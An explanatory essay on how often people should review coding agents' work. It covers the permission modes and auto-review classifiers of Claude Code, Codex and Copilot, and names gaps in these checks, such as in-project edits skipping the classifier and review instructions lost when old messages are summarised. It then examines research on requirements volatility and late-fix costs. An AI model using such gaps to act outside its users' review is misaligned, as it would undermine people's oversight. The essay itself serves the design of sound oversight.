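# How often autonomous coding agents should return to a human for review

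## Coding agents and the points at which people review their work

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal a person has set. Examples in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Unlike a chatbot, which gives a programmer text to copy into a project, a coding agent opens and changes the project's files itself, runs commands, and chooses its next step from the results. It can work for minutes or many hours before anyone looks at what it has done. Whoever gives it a task therefore chooses how much it does between human reviews, even if only by accepting a default setting.

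### What happens in one run

A run is the work an agent does between one human input and the next. The model receives the request and a description of its tools. It replies with text, a tool call (an instruction such as "open this file" or "run this command"), or both. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which replies again. Anthropic calls each pass through this cycle a turn. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call, so unless somebody has set a limit, the model's output determines when the agent returns to a person.

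Suppose a developer at a small company types: "Add CSV export to the billing system, so that finance can download a month's invoices." (CSV, or comma-separated values, is a plain-text table format that any spreadsheet opens.) The agent reads the request and any standing instructions the team keeps in the project, then searches for the code that handles invoices. It plans a function that turns invoices into rows, a web address that serves the file, a download button and some tests. It makes the edits and runs the tests. Two fail because the system stores amounts in cents and the new file shows 1250 where it should show 12.50. The agent reads the error output, corrects the function and reruns the tests, which now pass. It finishes with a short report. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same pattern as three phases, gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which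 repeat and blend into each other.

Now suppose finance wanted one row for each item on an invoice, because it books licences and support hours to different accounts. The request didn't say so, and the agent copied the layout of a billing page that lists one row per invoice. It wrote its tests from the same reading of the request, so they pass. Testing caught the error in the cents, but only someone who knows what finance needs can catch this one. How much harm it does depends on when that person reviews the work.

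### Five places where a person can step in

The earliest point at which people can review an agent's work is the plan. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files and run exploratory commands but normally can't edit the source code until the person approves a written plan. The person can approve it and let the agent proceed without routine prompts, approve it and check every edit, or send it back with changes. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes a workflow in which a developer asks Copilot for a plan and refines it in conversation. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises asking Codex for a plan when it is unclear how to split up a task.

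A plan takes a minute or two to read, and if it specifies "one row per invoice", the developer can correct the mistake before the agent writes the export. If the plan is only "add export function", the mistake is as hard to spot as it would be in the code. People seem to do most of their steering at the planning level. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry them out. These shares are rough because a model classified the decisions by reading transcripts.

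The next point of review is the approval of single actions, for which the tools offer their most fine-grained settings. The table lists the main ones from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Setting | What the agent can do without a person's approval |
| :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code: Manual | Read files |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Read and edit files, run common file commands (move, copy, make a folder) |
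| Claude Code: Auto | Everything that background safety checks let through |
| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Nearly everything; meant for isolated machines |
| Codex: untrusted | Run known-safe read operations; also edit files if the workspace is writable |
| Codex: on-request | Read, edit and run commands inside the workspace, with no network access |
| Codex: on-request with Auto-review | The same, plus whatever a second agent approves |
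| Codex: full access | Everything |

Coding agents now ask people for approval less often by default. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. In version 2.1.283 and later, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, checks actions instead of the person. By default, it blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and many other hazards. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person. Reaching either limit is an escalation trigger, an event that makes the agent ask a person a question or request approval. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex instead interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. This is a stop condition, a rule that ends a run regardless of what the agent would do next.

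None of this would have helped with the rows. In auto mode, ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and Codex's reviewing agent looks only at actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent works. An agent could therefore build the entire export wrongly without triggering a check. Auto mode also nudges the model to continue without clarifying questions, so it is less likely to ask what each row should represent. Manual approval does show a person each edit, but in fragments, and someone asked to approve a single command will mostly consider whether it is safe. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the typical failure approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, all approvals feel the same. He writes from experience and gives no measurements, but anyone who has clicked through many security warnings will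 find this plausible.

A person who is watching can also interrupt. In Claude Code, Escape cancels the running command and leaves the agent waiting. A correction typed during the run reaches the model as soon as its current tool calls finish. In Codex, Enter adds new instructions to the work in progress and Tab holds them for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that Copilot users can follow a session's log, token usage and length, and can steer the session with further prompts or stop it. A developer who noticed the agent copying the layout of the invoice page could correct the export with one sentence. But the developer has to be watching at that moment, and the task was delegated so that they could do something else.

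A checkpoint is a planned point at which a person reviews the work before it continues, so the review does not depend on luck. Claude Code uses the word differently, for automatic snapshots of files that let a user undo edits. These involve no reviewer and cannot reverse changes to databases or deployments. Programmers call a deliberately saved state of the code a commit. In the billing task, a good checkpoint comes right after the export function works and before the agent builds on it. Someone from finance opens a sample file, where the missing items are obvious even to a person who cannot read code.

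GitHub made this kind of review easier in March 2026. Until then, working with its agent meant opening a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before the team merges it. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes an update that lets the agent work on a separate branch of the code, where the developer can read the changes and ask for more before any pull request exists. In Claude Code, a permission rule can force a prompt before chosen commands, such as sending code to the shared repository, even in auto mode. The developer can also write an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block deployments until the developer lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds that instruction by re-reading the conversation, and in a long session the software compresses old messages into a summary that may omit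 it. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for a hard guarantee.

Stop conditions are a cruder way to bring the agent back. Developers who run Claude's agent loop from their own programs can cap the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the developer sets a goal, such as reaching a given performance score, and adds a limit, such as "stop after 5 tries". Copilot sessions have a 59-minute limit that nobody can extend, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* advises splitting larger tasks. Such limits protect a budget but help reviewers less, since they can end a run with the work half finished and nothing worth reviewing.

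The last point at which people review the work is the final pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two rules for this stage. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot supply one of them, so somebody else has to approve it. By default, the project's automated workflows also wait until a person clicks to allow them. An independent reviewer helps catch bugs and security holes, but may do little to catch a problem with the rows, because a colleague who never spoke to finance sees tidy code, passing tests and a report that matches both. Osmani warns against letting the agent's summary replace the review, and wants the reviewer to have the changes themselves, the test results, logs and known gaps.

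### What frequent and rare review cost

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that asking before every file change and command is a safe default, but it means a developer can't start a large task and walk away. Every review takes a person's time and interrupts their other work. Kief Morris's *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026) argues that people who insist on inspecting each line become a bottleneck, because agents produce code faster than anyone can read it. It recommends working instead on the harness, meaning the specifications, automated checks and guidance that shape what the agent produces. That is good advice for errors a check can detect. The team could add a rule about cents today, but could add one about rows only after somebody had discovered the misunderstanding.

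Reviewing rarely causes problems that take longer to notice. Suppose the agent carries on after the export and builds a monthly email that sends the file to finance, then an import into the accounting software, then documentation for both. The pieces work together, but they all assume one row per invoice. A review after the export would have meant rewriting one function, whereas a review after all four pieces means reworking all of them and possibly correcting the accounts. Osmani also lists drift from the objective as a hazard of longer runs, so the later pieces may introduce new errors.

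How often to review depends on where these two costs balance, and four quantities decide that.

Requirements can change while the agent works. Requirements volatility is the share of requirements added, deleted or modified in a given period. If finance switches to different accounting software on Tuesday, an export the agent built correctly on Monday is now wrong. An unattended run goes out of date sooner when requirements change faster.

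Many software engineers believe that an error takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system, a claim researchers call the delayed issue effect. If the claim is true and the effect is large, early checkpoints are easily worth the time they take, but most of the reason for them disappears if a late fix takes about as much effort as an early one.

Another factor is the agent's hazard rate, the chance that it will make a fatal error in the next unit of work if it has made none so far. A lower hazard rate allows a longer run at the same risk. Frontier models can now complete software tasks that would take a person hours.

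Each review takes time and catches only a share of the errors. Reviews that take longer should be less frequent. The right frequency is less clear when reviewers miss most errors, because stopping the agent often achieves little, but the errors remain. Moving the review to a better place, such as having the finance team check a sample file, may then help more than changing how often it happens.

### Minutes, steps, lines or human-hours

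Review frequency has to be measured in some unit, and no single unit suits all four quantities. Requirements change over calendar time, so minutes and days suit them. But minutes are a poor measure of what the agent has done, because a slow test suite can run for half an hour while the code stays the same.

Steps are easy to count, and a harness can limit them, but they vary widely in size. One action may open a file and the next may rewrite a module. In the study of Claude Code sessions, each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The average was about five for people the classifier rated as novices at the task and about twelve for experts. Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, in which people stay in the conversation, so these figures don't show how long an unattended run should be.

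The number of lines changed is the closest measure of how much a reviewer has to read, and so of how much effort a review takes. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a one-line change to a tax rate can do more harm than 400 lines of new tests.

The remaining unit is the human-hour of work, the amount a skilled person would do in an hour. Because it doesn't depend on the agent's speed, it allows comparisons between models. If the billing export would take a developer four hours and takes the agent 40 minutes, a rule of "review every hour" lets the agent do six human-hours of work between reviews. With a model twice as fast, the same rule allows twelve. The drawback of this unit is that somebody must estimate it, usually before the work exists.

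## How fast requirements change during a software project

A requirement is a written statement of something the software must do, such as "finance can download a month's invoices". *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) calculates requirements volatility by dividing the number of changes in a period by the total number of requirements, and others in the field use much the same ratio. If a billing system has 100 requirements and the team adds one and rewrites another in March, its volatility for March is 2%.

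The ratio is easy to calculate, but it ignores the size of each change. Correcting the heading of a requirement counts as one change, and so does adding a function that forces rework in five components. The ratio also needs a written list of requirements, which a developer who types one sentence to a coding agent doesn't have. Lane and Boehm (2007), in *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?*, suggest that projects without a fixed list count changes to the system's working capabilities instead. They also allow the rate to be stated either over time or per increment of development. This choice matters much more for an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon than for a human team working at a steady pace.

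### Monthly growth rates

Some of the field's most familiar figures come from the American consultant Capers Jones. In *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, Jones (2011) reports measured rates of change from below 1% to above 4% per calendar month during design and coding, so 1% to 3% is a reasonable middle range for calculations. He mostly uses function points, which measure how much functionality a program offers its users, so his examples describe growth and omit cases where the team swaps one requirement for another of the same size.

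Growth compounds because each month's percentage applies to a larger total. A system that grows 2% a month is 1.02^12, or 1.27, times its original size after one year. If instead 2% of the existing requirements change at random each month, some change more than once, and 1 − 0.98^12, or 22%, of the original requirements have changed at least once by the end of the year.

| Monthly rate | Growth in a year | Original requirements changed at least once in a year |
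| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1% | 13% | 11% |
| 2% | 27% | 22% |
| 3% | 43% | 31% |
| 4% | 60% | 39% |

Readers of Jones's article can't check the rates behind such a table. He doesn't say how many projects he measured or how, and he calls the data he does show hypothetical because his own software tool predicted them. His examples also show that the rate applies to only part of a schedule. He writes that an application of 10,000 function points with a 36-month schedule could easily gain another 3,000, whereas growth of 2% a month over all 36 months would double its size. His table for a system of that size adds 150 function points a month, for a total of 2,687, which implies about 18 months of growth.

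Jones expects software that is in use to grow by 4% to 15% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2% a month. The billing system from the earlier example is already in use, as is any established project to which a developer adds a feature with an agent's help.

Other researchers report totals for whole projects. Lane and Boehm summarise Ferreira and colleagues' survey of 232 projects, in which over 78% of respondents had experienced some requirements volatility and software grew by 32% on average because of it. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that 20% to 53% of the original requirements change before a project ends. Russell's *Assessing Requirements Volatility and Risk using Bayesian Networks* cites Stark's analysis of 44 system developments, in which volatility affected about 63% of the initial requirements. We can't convert these totals to monthly rates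 without knowing how long the projects lasted, but they are compatible with Jones's range, since growth of 2% a month reaches 32% after 14 months.

It is less clear how much change a project can tolerate. According to Davis and colleagues, Yourdon and Young reported that projects ran late or over budget whenever changes exceeded 0.5% to 1% a month. Erald Kulk, who wrote *Quantifying requirements volatility effects* (2008) with Chris Verhoef, told the Dutch IT magazine Computable that Jones considers growth of 2% to 5% manageable, but that some successful projects in Kulk's own data grew by 10% to 15%. These projects were often short. Kulk's model treats growth like compound interest, as Jones does, but also accounts for the length of the project. If the percentages are monthly, compounding explains why short projects can tolerate faster growth, since three months at 10% add 33% to a project,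 while two years at 2% add 61%.

Compounding in the rate of requirements change is negligible over a run that lasts hours. It is more useful for an agent's user to know how likely a change is to make part of the run's work wrong, which depends on when changes cluster and what causes them.

### Two releases at one company

The most traceable evidence comes from a study by Nurmuliani and colleagues of a company they call Global Development Systems. The company makes tools that developers use to build business software. It had roughly 100 developers in Australia and New Zealand, with product strategy and marketing in the United States. Anyone who wanted a change that might affect the schedule had to submit a form. The researchers read the forms, compared them with the specifications and interviewed the managers.

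The company assumed requirements would stay stable, so it ran its first release as a waterfall project, finishing each phase before starting the next. Over 16 months, staff submitted 78 change requests, 42 of which concerned requirements. Those 42 requests contained 118 separate changes (Nurmuliani, 2007, *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*). Requirements volatility was about 7% in April 2002 and rose to 16.85% in May, as reviews of the requirements specification were finishing. It was then between 4% and 7% a month until August, after which it fell to about 1% or less.

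Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall rate of 6%, averaged over the seven months in which requirements changed. Averaged over all 16 months, the rate is about 2.6% a month, close to the middle of Jones's range. But the rate in May, the peak month, was more than six times that average, so a team that planned its reviews around the average would have been badly prepared for it.

The second release moved the product to a new technical platform, and the company developed it in iterations. Nurmuliani counts 147 changes in this release, with the peak at the end of the design phase, when the project deleted 24 detailed requirements, modified 20 and added 2 in one month. Many of the deletions followed talks in which management and marketing realised that the team could not deliver some functions in this release. New requirements kept arriving during integration and field testing, and a large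 share of the additions were things everyone had overlooked. The project manager explained that "no one knew in the beginning that we would need these requirements".

These data cover only two releases at one large company, so they may not represent other projects. Many of the modifications only clarified a requirement's wording, which would not make finished code wrong. The curves also date each change by the month it was approved. Approval took about 20 days on average, so people had noticed the need for a change some weeks before it appeared in the data. A developer working with an agent can skip that delay by typing a new instruction.

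### Early peaks and late declines

Surveys have found a similar pattern in when requirements change. *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance* (Zowghi and Nurmuliani, 2002) reports survey answers on 52 Australian projects. Respondents recalled a high level of change during requirements analysis and more fluctuation after users had seen early prototypes. Change then fell, with a slight rise during coding and in-house testing. Each answer came from one person's memory of a project from the previous two years.

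In *Characterizing the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Systems Engineering Effort*, Peña and Valerdi (2010) asked experts how much requirements volatility they would expect in each phase of a project. Most expected more than 20% while a team is working out the concept and less than 5% by the time the system goes into operation. In a separate exercise, nine participants drew curves of volatility over a project, which showed small peaks just after the project moved from one phase to the next. Four of the nine thought changes during the concept phase shouldn't count as volatility, since settling the requirements is the purpose of that phase.

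These are expectations from a small group. *COSYSMO Requirements Volatility Workshop* (Valerdi and Peña, 2010) describes two rounds of the survey, each with about a dozen respondents. Most came from military and space projects, and they had more than 20 years of experience on average. Respondents whose projects were mostly software expected more late change than those whose projects were mostly hardware. That is plausible, because software is easier to change after testing than hardware such as a satellite.

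NASA's *R015*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, sets limits on requirements volatility rather than estimating it. The limit is 40% at the critical design review (where engineers examine the detailed design), 20% at the software integration review, and 10% at the test readiness review. The entry cites no sources for these figures and doesn't say over what period a project should count changes. The limits show how an organisation that writes safety-critical software wants requirements to settle.

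Requirements may look stable late in a project partly because managers stop accepting changes. NASA advises restricting changes after the critical design review to essential matters such as safety and compliance. Davis and colleagues distinguish the documented requirement from the user's actual need, which can change while the document stays the same. A project that refuses every change may therefore finish on time and within budget but deliver something its users no longer want. They argue that the cost of satisfying customers grows with the gap between changes in need and changes in the documents, so rewriting requirements when no need has changed is wasteful too. They illustrate this argument with graphs that have no scale, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. But because needs can change while the documents don't, the low rates of change at the end of the first release are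 weak evidence that a late review would have found nothing to change.

### Changes that follow the calendar and changes that follow the work

Davis and colleagues also separate changes in what people need from changes in what people think they need. Needs change when a tax law, a competitor's product or a company's accounting software changes. This happens at the same pace whether or not anyone is programming, so the number of such changes depends on how much time has passed. People's view of their needs changes when they read a specification, try a prototype or use an early version, so the number of these changes depends on how much work exists and who has seen it.

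Either kind of change could affect the billing export. A switch to different accounting software would be an outside event. The finance team needed rows for invoice items from the start, but will probably notice they are missing only when they see the output.

For the first release at Global Development Systems, Nurmuliani and colleagues recorded a reason for each of the 37 change requests that involved a single type of change. Judging by those reasons, about 21 reflect a better understanding of the product: design improvements, clarifications, and requirements that turned out to be missing, redundant, wrong or in conflict. The other 16 reflect outside demands and business decisions, such as new functions, a change in product strategy, obsolete features or a cut in scope. This split is rough because some of the design improvements were responses to new technology from other companies.

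Russell reports that Stark's analysis attributes 36% of volatility to customers, 28% to the people who developed the requirements and 36% to the system's developers. Customers also change their minds, so their share doesn't measure only outside change. In the University of Southern California surveys, every respondent agreed that a poor initial understanding of the system or of customer needs causes volatility, according to Valerdi and Peña. Changes in a company's structure and policies received the least support as a cause. An even split between the two kinds of change is a reasonable assumption for a calculation, though these findings don't give a precise ratio.

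The expected number of changes can then be written as:

expected changes = N × (c × T + k × W)

Here N is the number of requirements, T is the calendar time in months, and W is the work done, measured in months of the team's normal output. The rate of change that depends on calendar time is c, and the rate that depends on work done is k. A human team does one month of work per calendar month, so T and W are equal, and a study of human projects can measure only the sum of c and k. A figure such as "2% a month" is that sum. An agent works at a different pace from the team, so its T and W differ.

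### One day's run in a project with 100 requirements

A project with 100 requirements and volatility of 2% a month averages two changes a month, or about 0.095 per working day if a month has 21 working days. If changes arrive independently, the chance of at least one during a run of one working day is 1 − e^(−0.095), or about 9%. The chance is about 5% at 1% a month, 13% at 3%, and 55% at the first release's peak rate of 16.85%.

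In real projects, the 9% figure is lower for two reasons. First, changes come in batches. The 42 requests in the first release contained an average of 2.8 changes each. If the two monthly changes arrive in batches of that size, the chance that any arrive on a given day falls to about 3%, although the agent's user has nearly three changes to deal with when a batch arrives. Second, most changes don't affect the agent's current task. If the billing export depends on five of the 100 requirements, the chance that any of those five will change that day is about 0.5%. A new requirement could also affect the export, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

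Now suppose the agent does in that one day what the team would have done in a month. Only 1/21 of a month has passed, but a full month's work is done. The table assumes that half of the 2% depends on calendar time and half on the amount of work done.

| | Expected changes from outside events | Expected changes from people seeing the work | Chance of at least one |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Human team, one day | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9% |
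| Human team, one month | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| Agent, a month's work in one day | 0.05 | 1 | 65% |

The chance that requirements change during an agent's day of work depends heavily on how many changes come from outside events and how many come from people seeing the work. If every change came from outside events, the chance would be 9%, the same as for a human team's day, and the agent's speed would have no downside. If every change came from people seeing the work, the chance would be 86%, as if a month had passed. Making the agent twice as fast halves the expected number of outside changes during a given task but doesn't affect the number that come from people seeing the work. As the agent gets faster, hours therefore become a worse basis for scheduling reviews to catch changes.

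The 65% figure is the chance that the finished work contains at least one choice that somebody will want to change after seeing it. These changes don't arrive while the agent is running, because nobody has seen the work yet. Human teams discover some of these choices sooner. Nurmuliani found that engineers' detailed design analysis was among the leading origins of change in the first release, because people working out a design noticed gaps and raised them. An agent that fills such a gap with a guess leaves the guess in the code for a reviewer to find. The rate k for agents could therefore be higher or lower than the value used here, which comes from human teams.

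Outside events can also change the requirements after the run ends, while the work waits for review. If the wait is five working days, the chance of at least one such change somewhere in the project during that time is about 21% under the same assumptions, compared with about 5% during the run itself. Slow review therefore removes part of the benefit of a fast agent.

### What a checkpoint can reveal

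A reviewer can't learn from reading code that a tax rule has changed. Somebody has to hear the news and pass it on, and a checkpoint is only an opportunity to do so. More frequent checkpoints are an inefficient defence against outside events, because most of them would pass with no news. It makes more sense for the person who learns of a change to interrupt the run, or to let it finish and put the change into the next one. Lane and Boehm judge that projects can usually keep moving if they defer changes to the next increment, whereas continual change within an increment can bring a volatile project to a halt. Deferral can mean months of waiting for a human team, but when a run lasts an hour, it does little harm unless the change makes the current task pointless.

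A checkpoint is much better suited to changes that arise when people see the work, provided the right person is looking, which for the billing export means someone from finance. Even they won't discover everything by looking. Davis and colleagues list use of the current version as a separate trigger for new wishes, and finance may learn only at the end of the month that the file also needs a column for credit notes. No review during the run could have revealed that, which is a reason to put a small working version into real use before the agent builds more on top of it.

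The timing of the peaks suggests that the first checkpoints should come early. In the first release, change requests peaked about seven months after the project began, when reviewers had finished reading the specifications. Nurmuliani reports that in the second release, reviews of the design specification were the largest source of change. The Australian survey found that requirements fluctuated again after prototypes. In each case people changed their minds once they had something concrete to react to. An agent can produce a written plan within minutes and a first working version soon after, so its user can react to both before the agent has done much work that depends on them. For the billing task, that means one checkpoint at the plan and another at the first file that finance can open.

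The support for this is indirect. Companies schedule reviews at the end of a phase, so a peak at that point partly reflects the schedule. None of these researchers assigned some projects to early review and others to late review. In Zowghi and Nurmuliani's survey, requirements were less volatile in projects where developers and users communicated more often, but more volatile in projects with more user representatives. Frequent contact with one person who knows what is needed may work better than occasional meetings with many people. But these are correlations across 52 projects that respondents recalled from memory, and stable requirements could also make communication easier.

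The more familiar the work is, the sooner an agent can start checking in less often. The first release extended an existing product, and its requirements had largely settled by September, four months after the peak. The second introduced a new platform, and missing requirements turned up in almost every phase. Adding another export to a billing system that already has many resembles the first release, so the user can probably leave the agent alone for longer after an early look at its output. If the agent is building on a platform that nobody on the team has used, the user should expect to keep finding missing requirements well after the first version works.

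## What it costs to fix an error late

Some of an agent's choices will be wrong, and correcting them may take longer if a person notices after a month instead of an hour. This increase is called the delayed issue effect. Programmers often put it at a factor of 100, which would turn a half-hour fix to the billing export into 50 hours of work.

### Where the factor of 100 comes from

Barry Boehm, of the American defence contractor TRW, published the claim that errors cost more to fix later in a project in 1976, and made it famous with his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. His curve plots the relative cost of a fix against the phase in which a team detects and corrects the error, from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. The data came from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*,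 explains that the cost rises because a team that corrects a requirement late must also rework and retest the design, code, documentation and training material that depend on it. The same chart has a flatter line for smaller projects, from work Boehm published in 1980.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tried to trace the evidence to its origins. They read Boehm's line for large projects as showing a 100-fold increase in cost before the software is delivered. But they couldn't examine the data behind it, because the four original sources never published their individual data points. The units are also uncertain, since "cost" in those sources can mean calendar time, effort or price. Nearly every later citation they followed led back to Boehm's textbook or his related papers. They found only five other sources with data from real projects, and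 the underlying records for those are now unavailable too. One of them, a 1998 report on more than 66,000 defects at Hughes Aircraft, seems to show costs rising less than exponentially and sometimes falling from one phase to the next.

Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1.

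Other authors have mostly copied the steep version, and not always accurately. A well-known textbook by Roger Pressman puts the relative cost of fixing an error at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In notes titled *Rubric*, the French programmer Laurent Bossavit traces these numbers to 1981 course notes by an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", and finds little evidence that the institute existed. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, says the study people cite for the resulting chart does not exist. Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* describes another much-copied chart, by Robert Grady of Hewlett-Packard. The original compares errors that were all found after release by when they were made, whereas the copies compare requirements errors by when they were found. Grady had also written ten years earlier, apparently about the same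 study, that the time each fix took hadn't been recorded accurately, so he used averages from other studies.

Averages of published ratios have the same weakness. Berry reprints a table from a 2010 NASA report in which the mean of nine estimates is that a requirements error costs 177 times as much to fix in testing as during requirements. Menzies and colleagues had looked up the same nine estimates in an earlier NASA paper. Only Boehm's is based on data from real projects, and four are fictitious examples. One estimate of 1,000, for which its author gives no data, accounts for more than 60% of the sum of the nine.

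Hundreds of repetitions of the claim add very little to a few old measurements, though this doesn't show that the claim is false. It is still widely believed. When Menzies and colleagues asked 16 practitioners about the version that concerns requirements errors, the practitioners agreed with it more than with any of the ten other software "laws" in the survey. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) reports that all four software engineering textbooks its author still owned taught an exponential increase.

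### Fix times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on new data. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches a method called the Team Software Process. Developers who use it time their work to the minute and log every error that remains after the phase in which they made it. By November 2014 the institute's database held 212 projects with 47,376 defect logs. The researchers dropped 41 with too few defects, leaving 171 from 2006 to 2014. Many were web shops or banking systems, and most came from the United States and Mexico. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute, as the paper discloses.

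They calculated the time to fix an error from the work session in which the team removed it:

time to fix = working time in the session ÷ number of errors removed in it

If three people review a design for 30 minutes and deal with nine errors, the session counts as 90 minutes of work and each error as 10 minutes. The figure therefore includes the time spent finding the error by reading or running tests, correcting it, and checking that the correction worked. The table gives the median in minutes for selected phases.

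| When the team made the error | Earliest phase with enough data | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Before development | 10 (design inspection) | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 (design review) | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 12 | 14 | 13 |

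Only one of these increases passed the researchers' statistical tests: planning errors took three times as long to fix in unit test as in a requirements review. Coding errors took 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 in system test, or 1.3 times as long. One coding error in ten took more than 35 minutes in code review, and one in ten took more than 47 minutes in system test, so the increase wasn't steep for the slowest fixes either.

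The row for requirements errors is the most relevant to the billing export, because "one row per invoice" is a requirements error. The median fix time rises from 13 minutes in requirements review to 33 in integration test and 24 in system test. Menzies and colleagues treat differences like these as possible noise, since they couldn't distinguish the groups statistically. But a group could contain as few as 30 errors, and a test on so few can miss a real increase. The middle half of the fix times also spanned a wider range, 108 minutes in system test compared with 20 in requirements review. So a quarter of the requirements errors in system test took at least 108 minutes, whereas in review the slowest quarter began at 33 minutes or less. Fix times for the slowest cases therefore rose at least threefold, which is a real increase but far less than a hundredfold one.

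A median is also the wrong figure for deciding how often to review, because the total time a team spends fixing errors depends on the mean. Boehm and Basili estimate that 20% of defects cause about 80% of avoidable rework. If so, a defect in that group causes on average 16 times as much rework as one outside it. Dividing a session's time by its number of errors further hides these defects, because it averages the time for one very slow fix with the time for eight typos.

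Several other features of the data limit what they can show about agents. Every team used a process in which developers check their own work after each phase and colleagues then inspect it. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, so there was usually little time for later work to build on an early error. About a quarter of the errors concerned documentation, and the researchers did not separate serious errors from trivial ones. They also counted nothing after delivery. They point out that the older studies reported steep increases before delivery too, which is a fair argument against Boehm's curve, but the data still don't show what it takes to fix an error once customers are using the software.

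Menzies and colleagues say only that the effect can't be assumed to hold everywhere. They suggest that it may be a relic of the punch-card era, may occur only in very large systems, or may have shrunk because modern tools and methods make old code easier to change. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### Six years of fixes in one avionics project

One large project partly answers the objection that the projects were short. For *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) collected data from three organisations to study tools that scan code for defects. The largest project, number 615, produced software that runs on aircraft. It had a team of 48, ran from September 2008 to October 2014, and added or modified almost 800,000 lines of code.

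Derek Jones (not Capers Jones) analysed the project's 7,503 logged fixes in *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (The Shape of Code, 2020). The number of phases between a mistake and its correction explained about 6% of the variance in fix times. Adding who made the fix raised this to 14%, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest. He concludes that a later fix takes slightly longer, but that differences between people matter more.

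The 6% means that distance is a poor guide to how long any single fix will take, but average fix time can still increase with distance. In The Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a follow-up on the same project, Jones fitted a curve in which fix time grows with the square root of distance. On that curve, an error four phases old takes twice as long to fix as an error one phase old. A doubling would matter to a developer planning checkpoints, but it would justify far fewer of them than a factor of 100.

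Small errors also flatten the curve. In this project, 72% of fixes took less than ten minutes, and Jones supposes that these were typos and other small mistakes. A typo takes a minute to fix no matter when somebody finds it. Because the software was safety-critical, the team logged every mistake, including ones that other teams would have fixed without recording. Jones partly allowed for this by fitting separate curves to fixes that took at least five minutes and at least ten minutes.

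The avionics team also used the Team Software Process, and each major phase had its own review and inspection. So the project extends the finding to a large system and a long schedule, but not to a team that works without frequent review.

### Large systems, architecture and released software

Engineers on other large systems have reported much steeper costs. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed developers of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code. They write that finding faults before the parts are joined costs significantly less than finding them in the test laboratory, and that the company's internal cost data, which they didn't publish, were consistent with Boehm's. Their survey suggests that laboratory testing was expensive partly because it had to simulate real operating conditions, and 19% of the problems reported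 during testing came from the test environment itself. At workshops that Menzies and colleagues cite, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixes early in large projects, but they didn't provide the raw data either.

Newer estimates vary widely. Berry cites a 2016 source in which a requirements error costs 6.7 times as much to fix when found in testing as when found early. For whole systems, NASA used three methods and got factors of about 21, 61 to 78, and 157 to 186 for the same phase. The choice of method alone changed NASA's result almost ninefold, so a single multiplier is a poor basis for scheduling reviews.

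Costs don't always rise steeply in very large projects. Menzies and colleagues cite Walker Royce's account of a million-line missile defence system in which design changes took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and costs rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm and Basili credit good architecture, which divides a system into parts and connects them so that most fixes stay inside one small module. Menzies and colleagues accept that architectural decisions may still be too expensive to reverse late, even in projects where everything built on them is easy to change.

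An agent can make a decision of this kind in the first few minutes of a run. Suppose the billing agent creates a new database table with one record per exported invoice, then builds the monthly email and the accounting import around that table. To fix an error in the export, the developer would then have to correct the export function, change the table, convert its existing records, and revise everything that reads them. The developer could fix an error in the email's wording weeks later with almost no extra work.

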